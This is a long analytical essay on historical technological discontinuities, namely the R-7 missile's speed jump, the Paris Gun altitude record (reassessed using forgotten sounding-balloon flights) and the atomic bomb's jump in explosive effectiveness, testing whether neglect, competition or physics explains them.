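Jet bombers were considerably faster than the Constellation by 1957, but this hardly matters at that yearly rate, since starting from a bomber that crossed at 450 knots in 1955 also gives about 500 years. Using Grace's minimum missile speed of 7,000 knots gives about 340 years.

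The size of the jump depends heavily on the assumption that the record would have kept rising in a straight line. From 1919 to 1945 it rose from 106 knots to 288, or about 3.9% a year. At that rate, aircraft would have needed about 92 years to reach 10,000 knots, so the missile would have been 80 years early and the jump would be moderate. A constant percentage is not obviously a worse assumption than a straight line, because aircraft speeds had grown more than tenfold since 1903. But it implies that aeroplanes will cross the Atlantic at 10,000 knots in 2037, which looks very unlikely half a century after the SR-71 set a record of 1,569.

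### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Grace argues that somebody watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and the distance across an ocean determines how fast a missile must go to cross it. A forecaster could therefore have known that the record would jump once rockets had the range.

The history of rockets supports this. Germany's V-2 had a range of about 320 kilometres in 1944. By the formula above, it travelled at about 2,400 knots, eight times the speed of the Constellation. Soviet engineers then built rockets with ranges of about 600 kilometres and, by 1953, about 1,200 kilometres, or speeds of roughly 3,300 and 4,700 knots. The R-7 was a big step from there, but it only about doubled the speed. The earlier rockets don't appear in the Atlantic record because none could cross the ocean.

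So the size of the jump was predictable from school physics, but the date was much harder to predict. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody in the world knew how to build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket and that nobody would for a very long time. He was answering people who had been writing about such a weapon. The R-7 flew less than 12 years later. Soviet secrecy also kept outsiders from following the best rockets of the early 1950s, so the trend Grace describes would have been clearest to the people building them.

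The same reasoning works less well for the 1919 flight. A forecaster in 1913 could have seen that aeroplanes were becoming faster than liners and that their range was growing. But physics did not fix the speed of the first aeroplane to cross, so to predict the size of the jump, the forecaster would have had to guess how both trends would continue.

### A well-funded goal that jumped anyway

The missile is a harder case for the neglect claim. Two of the most powerful governments were competing to deliver weapons between continents, and by 1957 both were spending heavily on several methods. Speed also served the purpose more directly than it had in 1919, because a faster weapon gives the enemy less warning and is harder to shoot down. Even so, the need for range determined most of the missile's speed, since a missile designed only to beat a bomber could have flown at far less than 10,000 knots.

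The case supports Rob Bensinger's argument that physics, more than competition, sets the size of a jump. Shah's exception for totally new physics does not cover the missile's speed. Although the missile carried a bomb based on new physics, its path followed from laws that Newton published in 1687.

More competition could have made the jump smaller only by producing something faster than a bomber but slower than a ballistic missile. Unlike the backers of the first Atlantic cable, both governments were developing such a device. If the Navaho or the Burya had crossed the Atlantic in 1956 at about 1,700 knots, it would have been roughly 65 years ahead of the trend. The R-7 would then have been about 190 years ahead the following year, because AI Impacts would have calculated the new rate from 1919 and not from a single fast point. An expensive and successful rival would have reduced the missile's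 jump by more than half, but the jump would still have been large.

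## The Paris Gun

The R-7 missile broke a speed record because it had to fly a long way, and a German gun broke the altitude record in 1918 for much the same reason. From March to August, its crew shelled Paris from about 75 miles (120 kilometres) away, and the shells climbed to about 42 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) puts the gun 227 years ahead of the earlier trend in the height reached by any man-made object.

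That figure is almost certainly far too high, because it leaves out weather balloons. Meteorologists had sent balloons to 30 kilometres by 1910 and 37 kilometres by 1914, so the gun beat the previous record by only about a seventh.

### Why the shells went so high

Krupp, the German arms maker, built the gun under the engineer Fritz Rausenberger. The Germans wanted to frighten the people of Paris, since the gun could never have destroyed the city. They needed the shells to go high only to make them go far.

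Air is densest near the ground, so it slows a shell most there. Talman (1922), in *METEOROLOGY*, puts half of the atmosphere's mass below about 3.5 miles and seven-eighths below ten miles. A shell fired steeply soon climbs above nearly all of the air and can coast through the thin remainder with little drag. The Paris Gun therefore fired at about 55 degrees rather than 45, the angle that gives the longest range in a vacuum.

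Without drag, the peak of the flight depends only on the range and the angle:

peak height = range × tan(angle) ÷ 4

For a range of 120 kilometres and an angle of 55 degrees, this gives a peak of 43 kilometres, close to the recorded 42.3. Even at 45 degrees, a shell with that range would have peaked at 30 kilometres. Any gun that could hit Paris from that distance therefore had to send its shells very high.

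Drag still roughly halved the gun's range. Its shells left the barrel at 1,640 metres a second, which would have carried them about 260 kilometres in a vacuum, but the gun's greatest range was 130 kilometres.

### What Krupp gave up for range

Krupp's engineers took worn-out barrels from 38-centimetre naval guns and fitted each with a longer, narrower tube. The finished barrel was over 30 metres long and needed bracing to stop it drooping. Each shell weighed 106 kilograms but held only about 7 kilograms of explosive, because its walls had to be thick enough to withstand firing.

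The gun was accurate enough to hit a city but nothing smaller. Each shot wore so much steel from the barrel that the next shell had to be slightly wider, so Krupp numbered the shells and the crew fired them in order. After 65 shots the barrel went back to the factory for reboring.

The gun frightened people but did little else for the German army. The crew fired between 320 and 367 shells, which killed about 250 people and wounded 620. Within days of the first attack, thousands of Parisians were queuing at the railway stations to leave.

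Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the project's cost. Krupp made seven barrels out of old ones, and about 80 sailors operated the gun, so it was probably a small project by the standards of the war.

No other country seems to have been building a gun with anything like this range. The best American gun could fire about 31 kilometres, and the longest earlier bombardment was by a German gun about 45 kilometres from its target. Many Parisians at first blamed an airship flying too high to see or hear.

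Grace suggests that a gun like this had been feasible for some time but had not been worth building. The reused barrels fit that suggestion. So does the fact that no army made such guns a normal part of its artillery, even after Krupp made one of similar range in the 1930s with much less barrel wear. As with the *Great Eastern*, other builders seem not to have tried to beat the record because it was of little use to them.

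### The balloons missing from the record

Grace gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as around one mile, set by another German gun. This must be a slip, because AI Impacts itself lists a balloon at 4,000 metres in 1784 and another at 7,280 metres in 1803. The other German gun was a naval gun of 1914. The figure of 227 years makes sense if that gun's shells could reach about 17,800 metres, on a straight line that starts from the balloon of 1784 and rises by 106 metres a year:

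(42,300 − 17,800) ÷ 106 − 4 ≈ 227 years

A height of 17,800 metres is 11 miles, so the "1 mile" may simply have lost a digit.

More seriously, 17,800 metres was not the record in 1914. AI Impacts took its balloon heights from a list of flight records that mostly covers crewed balloons, and searched separately for shells. Its researchers could not think of any other kind of object that might have gone higher between 1803 and the German V-2 rocket of 1942. But they warned that altitude data depend unusually heavily on imagination, because so many kinds of object might hold the record, and that their own data were especially likely to be incomplete.

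Since the 1890s meteorologists had been sending up sounding balloons, which carry instruments but no crew. Talman explains that the usual kind was a rubber bag partly filled with hydrogen. The gas expanded as the bag rose into thinner air, until the bag burst at roughly the height its operators had chosen. A parachute brought down the instruments, along with a ticket offering a reward to whoever found them. An expedition in Lapland sent up 72 of these balloons and got 41 back, one of them after three years in a lake.

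Sounding balloons went far higher than people could. *The Dominion of the Air*, a history of ballooning, reports that one called the "Cirrus" recorded 61,000 feet (about 18,600 metres) by the mid-1890s. That is higher than the 17,800 metres that AI Impacts seems to have used for 1914. *The New Science Of The Air* reports that sounding balloons later often rose above 15 miles (24 kilometres). NOAA (1913), the American weather and ocean agency, has a photograph of the launch of one that reached 23,870 metres in California.

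Two flights went higher still. King Country Chronicle's *TWENTY-THREE MILES HIGH* (September 1914), a New Zealand newspaper report, says a balloon from the observatory at Pavia in Italy had recently reached 37,000 metres. It gives the previous best as 30,400 metres, at Huron in South Dakota on 1 September 1910.

The table places these flights in the altitude record. A dash in the last column means the source gives no jump for that object.

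| Object | Year | Height in kilometres | Published jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris from a gunpowder explosion | 1280 | about 2.5 | – |
| First hydrogen balloon with a crew | 1783 | 2.7 | – |
| Hot-air balloon | 1784 | 4.0 | 1,032 |
| Balloon | 1803 | 7.3 | 1,693 |
| Sounding balloon "Cirrus" | by 1896 | 18.6 | – |
| Sounding balloon, Huron | 1910 | 30.4 | – |
| Sounding balloon, Pavia | by 1914 | 37.0 | – |
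| Paris Gun | 1918 | 42.3 | 227 |
| V-2 rocket | 1942 | 85 | 120 |
| V-2 rocket | 1944 | 174.6 | 11 |
| Metal pellets, after one day | 1957 | 864,000 | 35 |

The two earliest jumps, both made by balloons, look enormous, but their size depends on guesses about earlier altitudes. AI Impacts estimated how high debris from the explosion rose, and thinks ancient kites may have flown almost as high. Neither balloon jump is among the ten large, robust jumps.

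### How much of the jump is left

With the Pavia balloon as the previous record, the straight line from 1784 rises by about 254 metres a year, and the gun's lead almost disappears:

(42,300 − 37,000) ÷ 254 − 4 ≈ 17 years

By the same method the Pavia balloon was itself about 27 years ahead of the trend, further than the gun.

A rural New Zealand newspaper is an imperfect source for a measurement made in Italy, and the measurement was difficult. The balloon's instruments measured height by air pressure, which at 37 kilometres is less than half a per cent of its value at sea level. An error of a thousandth of sea-level pressure would make the measured height wrong by about two kilometres.

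Talman, who chaired a committee of the American Meteorological Society, gives slightly different records of nearly 22 miles (about 35.4 kilometres) for a sounding balloon and 24 miles (38.6 kilometres) for a pilot balloon. Pilot balloons carry no instruments, and observers on the ground track them to measure the wind. Talman was writing in 1922 and does not date either flight, so the pilot balloon may have flown after the gun. But his figure for the sounding balloon is close enough to the newspaper's that both may describe the same flight.

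The size of the gun's jump depends on which of these records we accept and on the shape of the trend. In the next table, we start every trend from the 1784 balloon and assume the flight to 35.4 kilometres took place by 1914.

| Previous record | Height in kilometres | Jump on a straight line | Jump at constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| German naval gun, 1914 | about 17.8 | 227 years | 71 years |
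| Huron balloon, 1910 | 30.4 | 49 years | 13 years |
| Talman's sounding balloon | 35.4 | 25 years | 7 years |
| Pavia balloon, by 1914 | 37.0 | 17 years | 4 years |

The jump is no longer large in any row that includes a balloon. It would reach 100 years on a straight line only if the 1914 record were below about 25 kilometres, which would require the Huron, Pavia and Talman figures all to be at least five kilometres too high. The more ordinary flights to 24 kilometres would then leave a jump of slightly over a century. This is possible but seems unlikely.

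AI Impacts thought the Paris Gun was almost certainly at least a moderate jump in altitude, even if its data was incomplete. That is right if altitude had been growing linearly. If it had been growing by a constant percentage, the gun may not have been a discontinuity at all.

The gun was still a large advance for artillery. It fired nearly three times as far as the gun behind the longest earlier bombardment, whose shells had peaked at an altitude of only about 10 kilometres. But the metric on the list is the altitude reached by any man-made object, and the Paris Gun's shells rose only slightly higher than a rubber balloon had.

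### The V-2 and the pellets of 1957

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having guns like this one. In the 1930s the German army took up rockets as a replacement, and that work led to the V-2. A test flight in October 1942 reached 85 kilometres, twice as high as the gun's shells had gone, again mainly because a weapon with a long range has to go high. AI Impacts notes that one early V-2 became the first rocket to reach what people then called space because it went up more steeply than its operators intended.

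The published jump for the V-2 in 1942 is 120 years. A straight line from the balloon of 1784 to the Paris Gun gives about 125 years, and adding the sounding balloons doesn't change this because they fall between the line's two ends. But the line ignores that the record had been rising faster since the 1890s. If the record is assumed to have grown by a constant percentage each year since 1784, the V-2 was about 16 years early. Grace left this jump off her list of ten because she did not judge it robust.

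In 1944 another V-2 reached 174.6 kilometres on a vertical flight. This doubled the record again, but the researchers count it as only 11 years of progress because they compared it with a much faster trend than they used for earlier records.

The scientist Fritz Zwicky was the first record setter since the makers of the early balloons who clearly wanted distance from the ground for its own sake. In October 1957 he used a rocket and shaped charges, explosives that throw out metal at very high speed, to fire centimetre-sized pellets away from the Earth. At least one apparently went into orbit around the Sun. AI Impacts estimates that it was still moving at about 10 kilometres a second as it escaped the Earth's gravity. At that speed it would travel 864,000 kilometres in a day, more than 600 times as far as any earlier object.

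The pellet's 600-fold increase counts as a jump of only 35 years, or 66 if the pellet is treated as having reached its greatest distance from the Earth on the first day. Rockets had been raising the record so fast by 1957 that the researchers treated its growth as exponential. At about 20% a year, a 600-fold increase takes 35 years. If they had fitted a straight line to the same rockets, it would take thousands. So by the published figures, the Paris Gun's shell, which went less than two and a half times as high as the supposed earlier record, made a jump more than six times as large in years as the pellet's.

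The pellets also nearly escaped notice. AI Impacts says it did not think to look for them at first and might easily have missed them if it had considered only space probes. It would then have credited the jump to a later spacecraft.

### Whether anyone was trying to go higher

Before 1918 three groups of people were sending objects to great heights, and most of them had goals other than height. Gunners wanted range, and armies spent enormous sums on artillery during the war. But they also wanted heavy shells, accuracy and durable barrels, and the Paris Gun's designers sacrificed all three for range.

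Balloonists came closest to wanting height for its own sake, and some risked their lives for it. In 1862 Henry Coxwell and James Glaisher rose to about 9,000 metres, where Glaisher lost consciousness. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes a later flight on which two of the three men aboard, Sivel and Croce-Spinelli, died from lack of oxygen. In 1901 Arthur Berson and Reinhard Süring reached 10,800 metres in an open basket.

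Berson and Süring's flight also gave scientists a reason to stop going up themselves. It proved that unmanned sounding balloons sent up on the same day gave reliable measurements, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Süring and Berson's Balloon Ascent on 31st July 1901*. Nobody went higher in a balloon until 1927, while unmanned balloons had doubled their own record by 1914.

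The meteorologists sending up those balloons wanted to measure temperature and wind. Extra height had some scientific value. Talman describes how the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort sent up hundreds of balloons and announced in 1902 that the air stops getting colder above about six and a half miles, which was the discovery of the stratosphere. But weather hardly ever reaches above ten miles, which was also the average height of an ascent, so few of these flights can have been attempts at a height record.

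Many institutions studied the upper air. *The New Science Of The Air* names eight such observatories in Europe, four of them in Germany, and mentions others. The King Country Chronicle reports that weather observers in all the large countries sent up balloons simultaneously at regular intervals. Each balloon was only about six feet across, so a flight was probably cheap, but governments also had to pay for the observatories and their staff.

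Nearly everyone who raised the altitude record did so as a by-product of other work, but many people were raising it. With the Paris Gun, artillery engineers took the record from meteorologists, so the jump came from outside the group that had held it. Within artillery, the jump came from an insider, an experienced gunmaker that reused its own old barrels.

### A neglected metric or a neglected record

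If the jump really were 227 years, the Paris Gun would be one of the best cases for the neglect claim. Hardly anyone was trying to raise the altitude of man-made objects in general. Then one company built a strange weapon for its psychological effect, using parts it already had, and more than doubled the record. Grace similarly suggests that altitude may have followed changing demand for loosely related things more than technology.

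Including the balloon flights removes most of the jump that this story would explain. Few people pursued the metric, yet it doubled between the mid-1890s and 1914 as a side effect of weather research. Those gains probably came in fairly small steps, because meteorologists flew so many balloons. In France alone, 65 balloons passed 11 kilometres in 1899. However, nobody can rule out a large jump by one balloon without a fuller list of flights.

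The gun does show that neglect can also produce jumps by leaving gaps in the data. Nobody in 1918 was keeping a list of the highest man-made objects of every kind. Balloonists and gunners each made comparisons within their own field. The Poverty Bay Herald's *ALTITUDE OF 25 MILES* (1935) reported a Soviet claim to a "world record ascent" by an unmanned balloon at 129,855 feet (39.6 kilometres), nearly three kilometres below the peak of the Paris Gun's shells 17 years earlier.

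Anyone who reconstructs the history of a record has to think of every kind of object that might have held it. If they miss one kind, its steps disappear and the next record looks like a leap. This is much less likely with a metric that people compete over, because the competitors keep track of the record. So even if neglect had no effect on technology, neglected metrics would appear to jump more often.

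Altitude reached by people is a useful comparison, because balloonists and pilots did compete over it and an international federation has certified many of their records since the early twentieth century. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight, which came 23 years ahead of the previous trend. Competition may have made that progress smoother, or only made the list of records more complete. For the Paris Gun, the incomplete list of records explains most of the difference, so the gun should probably come off Grace's list of ten events.

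## The first nuclear weapons

Adding the missing balloons removes most of the Paris Gun's jump, but no forgotten explosive could remove the atomic bomb's. Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Of the ten events, only the Pyramid of Djoser was further ahead of its trend.

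### Relative effectiveness

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the job of one unit of its own weight. A kilogram of an explosive with a factor of 2 does the work of two kilograms of TNT. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about 4,670 kilograms and exploded with the energy of about 21,000 tons of TNT:

21,000,000 ÷ 4,670 ≈ 4,500

AI Impacts used the weight of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons but only the weight of the explosive for chemical explosives, so the comparison slightly understates the jump.

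The trend before 1945 was very slow. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, had a factor of roughly 0.5. The best chemical explosive before Fat Man was hexanitrobenzene, which AI Impacts dates to 1942 and which has a factor of about 1.8. Grace expresses the change in doublings: the record doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then more than eleven times at once. With growth at a constant percentage, about 0.11% a year, the jump is:

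ln(4,500 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln(1.8 ÷ 0.5) × 1,142 − 3 ≈ 6,970 years

where 1,142 is the number of years between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene.

Several of the other large jumps might not look large if a different curve were fitted to past progress, but this one stays large. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it ignores gunpowder and uses only later explosives, and a straight line gives about four million years. For the jump to be less than a century, chemical explosives would have had to be improving by about 8% a year, doubling in power every nine years, and they had never improved that fast.

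### What the energy cost

The bomb was a much smaller advance in explosive energy per dollar, if it was an advance at all. AI Impacts collected these rough costs, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the nine bombs built by 1946, with development | $111,000 |
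| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The $16,800 figure is based on an anecdote. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot whether he knew what the bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate exclude the steel casing and other non-explosive parts of a conventional bomb. So the two kinds of weapon may have cost about the same per unit of energy, but the evidence is weak.

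Energy is also a poor measure of destruction. The distance at which a blast flattens a given kind of building grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows more slowly than the energy. Fat Man released as much energy as about 21,000 tons of TNT, but by that rule its blast covered only about as much ground as 760 separate one-ton charges. Dropping those charges would still have taken at least 80 full loads for a B-29, the largest American bomber of the war, while Fat Man needed one. Grace points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) that the aircraft and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they dropped.

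In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimated that the atomic bombs made during the war would have killed people at about the same cost as ordinary firebombing, counting the whole cost of development. He estimated that by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper.

Grace saw some support here for an idea close to the neglect claim, because the first nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power for a given weight but hardly changed the cost of explosive power, which people care about more. However, the first bombs were expensive partly because the United States was paying for speed. A slower programme might have produced a sharp fall in cost too.

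### Who was improving chemical explosives

Every major military power employed chemists to work on explosives between the wars. Their most important success was RDX, which is about 1.6 times as effective as TNT. German chemists had known of it since the 1890s, but it was dangerous and expensive to make. In the 1930s, British government chemists at Woolwich, in London, worked out how to produce it in quantity. During the war, chemists at the University of Michigan found a cheaper process, and the American government built a very large plant in Tennessee to use it.

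Energy per kilogram was one aim in developing explosives, and in some weapons an important one. A torpedo has little room for its charge, so navies were willing to pay for mixtures containing RDX. But armies also wanted explosives that were cheap, that workers could melt and pour safely into shells, and that would not go off when dropped. TNT did well on all of these. Hexanitrobenzene, the official record holder, had almost no military value because it was too unstable for ordinary use.

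Governments often chose less powerful explosives for large bombs. AI Impacts notes that the biggest British bombs apparently contained amatol, a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate. Ammonium nitrate alone is 0.42 times as effective as TNT, but at the prices in the table it delivered the same energy for about half the money. People trying to maximise energy per kilogram would not have diluted TNT with something weaker.

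Governments spent heavily on chemical explosives, but most of the money went on making them. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts American wartime spending on bombs, mines and grenades at $2.8 billion, about one and a half times the cost of the atomic programme. It is unclear how much governments spent on research into better explosives, but Grace is surely right that it was far less than the cost of the atomic bomb.

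Explosives improved slowly before 1945 mainly because chemistry left so little room for improvement, and more research would not have helped much. A chemical explosive has to carry its own oxygen, which limits the energy it can hold. Petrol holds nearly ten times as much energy as TNT because it takes oxygen from the air. After eighty more years of work, chemists still have no practical explosive much more than twice as effective as TNT.

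### From fission to the Manhattan Project

The jump came from nuclear physicists, who had not been working on explosives. Ord describes how Enrico Fermi's group split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that the atoms were breaking apart, a process called fission, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

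Each fission releases neutrons, which can split more atoms, so a chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. Leo Szilard had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. Once Hahn's result was public, three other physicists had the same idea within about a week.

Scientists saw the military use almost at once. In April 1939, two chemists wrote to the German army predicting an explosive "many orders of magnitude more powerful than the conventional ones", according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog. In May, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and two colleagues in Paris applied for a patent on a crude atomic bomb under a French title meaning "improvements to explosive charges".

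Nobody yet knew how much material a bomb would need. Francis Perrin, also in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, which would have made a bomb impractical. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from the Nazis working in Britain, calculated that a pound or two might be enough if the uranium was nearly pure. Their figure was too low, but close enough to persuade the British government to set up the MAUD committee to study the bomb.

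American officials acted more slowly than the British. For three years the American programme was a small committee with little money, and its head filed away Britain's MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The United States spent about $15 million before September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over what became the Manhattan Project, and about $1.8 billion in the next three years.

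Ord puts the project's total cost at $1.83 billion up to August 1945. Estimates in today's money range from about $20 billion to $30 billion, depending on the adjustment for inflation. Estimates also differ slightly in what they include. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, for example, leaves out $76 million for modifying bombers and training their crews. In 1944, the most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of the American economy's output, but the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of the war. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and because so many quit, roughly half a million worked on it at some point.

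Research, including the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's money. About 60% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous factories separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and 20% to Hanford in Washington state, where reactors turned uranium into plutonium.

### The rival programmes

Five governments had nuclear programmes during the war, but only the American one was large.

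| Country | Size of the effort |
|---|---|
| United States | $1.83 billion; 125,000 workers at the peak |
| Germany | 8 to 10 million marks; fewer than 1,000 scientists |
| Japan | about 1/400 of American spending; about 100 researchers |
| Soviet Union | about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 |
| Britain | no reliable total |

The lower German budget and the number of scientists come from DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*. The higher budget comes from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* by Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), who estimate that a mark was about as large an expense for the German economy as a dollar was for the American one. On that basis, the German effort was about 1/200 the size of the American one. Germany could have afforded more, since it spent two billion marks on the V-2 rocket.

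Germany's nuclear effort was tiny, and historians disagree about whether its scientists were trying to build a bomb at all. Mark Walker thinks they worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb project. They point out that nobody in Germany produced a calculation like the one by Frisch and Peierls, and that the army's long report of February 1942 contained no work on how a bomb would explode.

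The 1/400 figure for Japan comes from the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2007). According to the Nuclear Museum, the Japanese army and navy worked separately because they disliked each other. A naval committee concluded in 1943 that Japan would need ten years to make a bomb, and that neither Germany nor the United States could finish one during the war.

Britain had the best early science. When Roosevelt proposed working together in August 1941, Churchill was unenthusiastic because the British were ahead, according to another page from the Nuclear Museum. But the MAUD committee had estimated that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. Britain eventually sent scientists to the Manhattan Project. After the war, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, was asked in Parliament what Britain's own research had cost, and he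 replied that it would be very difficult to estimate (Hansard, 1945).

The Americans did not know how far ahead of Germany they were. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without credible reports of a German project. Fear of German competition was therefore one reason for the American investment, though Germany was spending about half a per cent as much.

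### Why there was no weak atomic bomb

The simplest explanation for the jump is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Grace describes this difference in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), the source of these figures.

| Material | Energy in megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 3 |
| TNT | 4.6 |
| Petrol | 44 |
| Hydrogen | 142 |
| Tritium, by radioactive decay | 583,529 |
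| Uranium, by fission | 80,620,000 |

Her table lists nothing between hydrogen and tritium, which holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram. A trend based on chemical energy could not continue smoothly into one based on nuclear energy.

But the energy available does not determine the size of the first jump. Fat Man weighed 4,670 kilograms, and its explosion came from the fission of little more than one kilogram of material, so its designers used only a tiny part of the energy advantage available from fission. If the bomb had released 2,500 times less energy, it would have been no more powerful for its weight than hexanitrobenzene. Grace compares this with jet cars, which can go much faster than piston-engined cars. The first jet car to take the speed record beat it only narrowly, and later ones increased the margin. Why did atomic bombs not also start with a narrow lead?

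Her answer is critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out, so designers could not start with a small, weak bomb and improve it. She argues that if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then suddenly very powerful ones.

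The writer Gwern objected in a comment that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Poor-quality plutonium can start its chain reaction too early and blow itself apart before releasing much energy. The Davy Crockett, a small American weapon of the 1960s, yielded only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that Grace meant energy per unit of weight, which was still very high for the Davy Crockett. Its projectile weighed about 35 kilograms and released nearly 300 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

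Even if Fat Man had fizzled with a yield of 500 tons, it would have set a record, at about 100 times the effectiveness of TNT and more than 3,500 years ahead of the trend. The jump would have been less than a century only if the yield had been under ten tons. Gwern is right that critical mass does not rule out small explosions, but nobody has suggested a plausible first bomb that weak.

### Why the money came so suddenly

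Grace thinks that the money had little to do with the size of the jump, even though explosives research went from modest budgets to one of the largest projects in history at the same time. A smaller programme would have taken longer, but its first bomb would probably have been about as powerful.

The costs of the two kinds of bomb support her argument. Ord estimates that the process for making uranium bombs cost about three times as much as the one for plutonium bombs and produced fewer bombs. The Hanford plant and Los Alamos together cost about $460 million by the end of 1945, so if the Manhattan Project's leaders had been sure that plutonium would work, they could have dropped the uranium work and built the same Fat Man for roughly a quarter of what the project spent. They pursued both because they were in a hurry. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later used existing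 engineering techniques to develop centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

Grace suggests that the power of the bomb may explain the spending instead. If shops sold toothpaste only by the bucket, people would buy buckets, even if they preferred small tubes. Similarly, a government could not spend slightly more to get a slightly better explosive. It had to pay for a complete nuclear industry or get nothing. The war added urgency. Grace could find no reason why fission was discovered just before the largest war in history, and treats the timing as a coincidence.

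Spending also rose suddenly because, by the time physicists understood fission, a rich country could already afford to build the bomb at full scale. Grace reasons that if people take up each project as soon as it is worth its cost, no new technology should suddenly be worth far more than it costs. That reasoning doesn't fit the atomic bomb, because nobody had considered one in the 1920s and rejected it as too expensive.

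She says that the United States tried to build a nuclear weapon basically as soon as it realised it could, though American officials neglected the idea for about three of the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb. In those years the field had few people and little money, as the neglect claim requires, but there were no easy gains for them to miss. If the committee had spent ten times as much in 1940, the country might have had a bomb in 1944, but the record would have jumped just as far.

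### Whether scarcity mattered as much as physics

Inventors usually build a crude device first to check that an idea works. The first laser, for example, was not much use, although lasers have advantages over ordinary lamps as large as those of nuclear explosives over chemical ones. The Manhattan Project skipped this stage and went almost straight to weapons that an aircraft could carry. One explanation is that uranium-235 and plutonium were too scarce to use up on experiments. If so, the jump in explosive power was abrupt as much because of this scarcity as because of the energy in the atom.

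Enriched uranium and plutonium were both scarce. Popp and colleagues estimate that Oak Ridge, a complex that cost about $1.2 billion, had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium in total by the middle of August 1945. The Hiroshima bomb, Little Boy, used 64 kilograms. Its designers never tested one because they didn't have enough enriched uranium to do so. Plutonium was easier to produce in quantity, but Hanford sent its first batches to Los Alamos only in February 1945. If both materials had been plentiful, engineers might first have exploded a large, crude device that no aircraft could lift.

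However, physics would have made even a clumsy nuclear weapon a large jump in explosive power per kilogram. Little Boy was a crude design that fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel and wasted most of the uranium, yet it was still about 3,000 times as effective per kilogram as TNT. A test device with Fat Man's yield and ten times its weight would have been 450 times as effective as TNT, and nearly 5,000 years ahead of the trend. Engineers later had to work hard to make nuclear weapons small enough to compare with conventional bombs.

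The reply seems right for energy per unit of weight. Scarcity explains why the first atomic bomb was also a usable weapon, while the first intercontinental missile hardly was. It explains much less about the 7,000 years.

Scarcity did affect which countries could compete. A country needed huge factories before it could make a single bomb, and nobody knew in advance how large they had to be. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. Japan and the Soviet Union also lacked uranium. After Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, the Soviet government greatly expanded its programme, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

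### Few competitors and a great deal of money

Many governments and companies worked on chemical explosives, and power for a given weight was an important goal, though not their only one, so the older trend was not neglected in the ordinary sense. The jump came from physicists outside the field, who used a different source of energy. Explosives experts did help them. Fat Man used carefully shaped chemical charges to squeeze its plutonium, and George Kistiakowsky, who had led American research on explosives, helped make those charges work.

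The history of atomic bombs themselves supports one part of the neglect claim, that there were few competitors. Five governments knew of the idea, but only one paid for factories, and Germany and Japan together spent less than 1% as much. No rival was close enough to take the record with an earlier or weaker bomb.

The part about low investment fits this case much less well. Spending was low until 1942, and before 1939 there was no field to invest in. But the United States spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years, which should have produced some intermediate steps if heavy spending makes progress smooth. Instead, the record for explosives did not improve until the first test in July 1945. The gain was also expensive, so it seems unlikely that a modest effort could have achieved it earlier.

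More competitors would probably have changed the date of the jump but not its size. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of Fat Man, with about the same yield, and a German or British team that won the race would have needed the same critical mass. This is why Rob Bensinger used the atomic bomb to argue that physics matters more than competition, and why Christiano, who expects gradual progress, treats it as an exception. The same physics also helps explain why so few countries competed, since it made the smallest useful programme too expensive for most countries at war.

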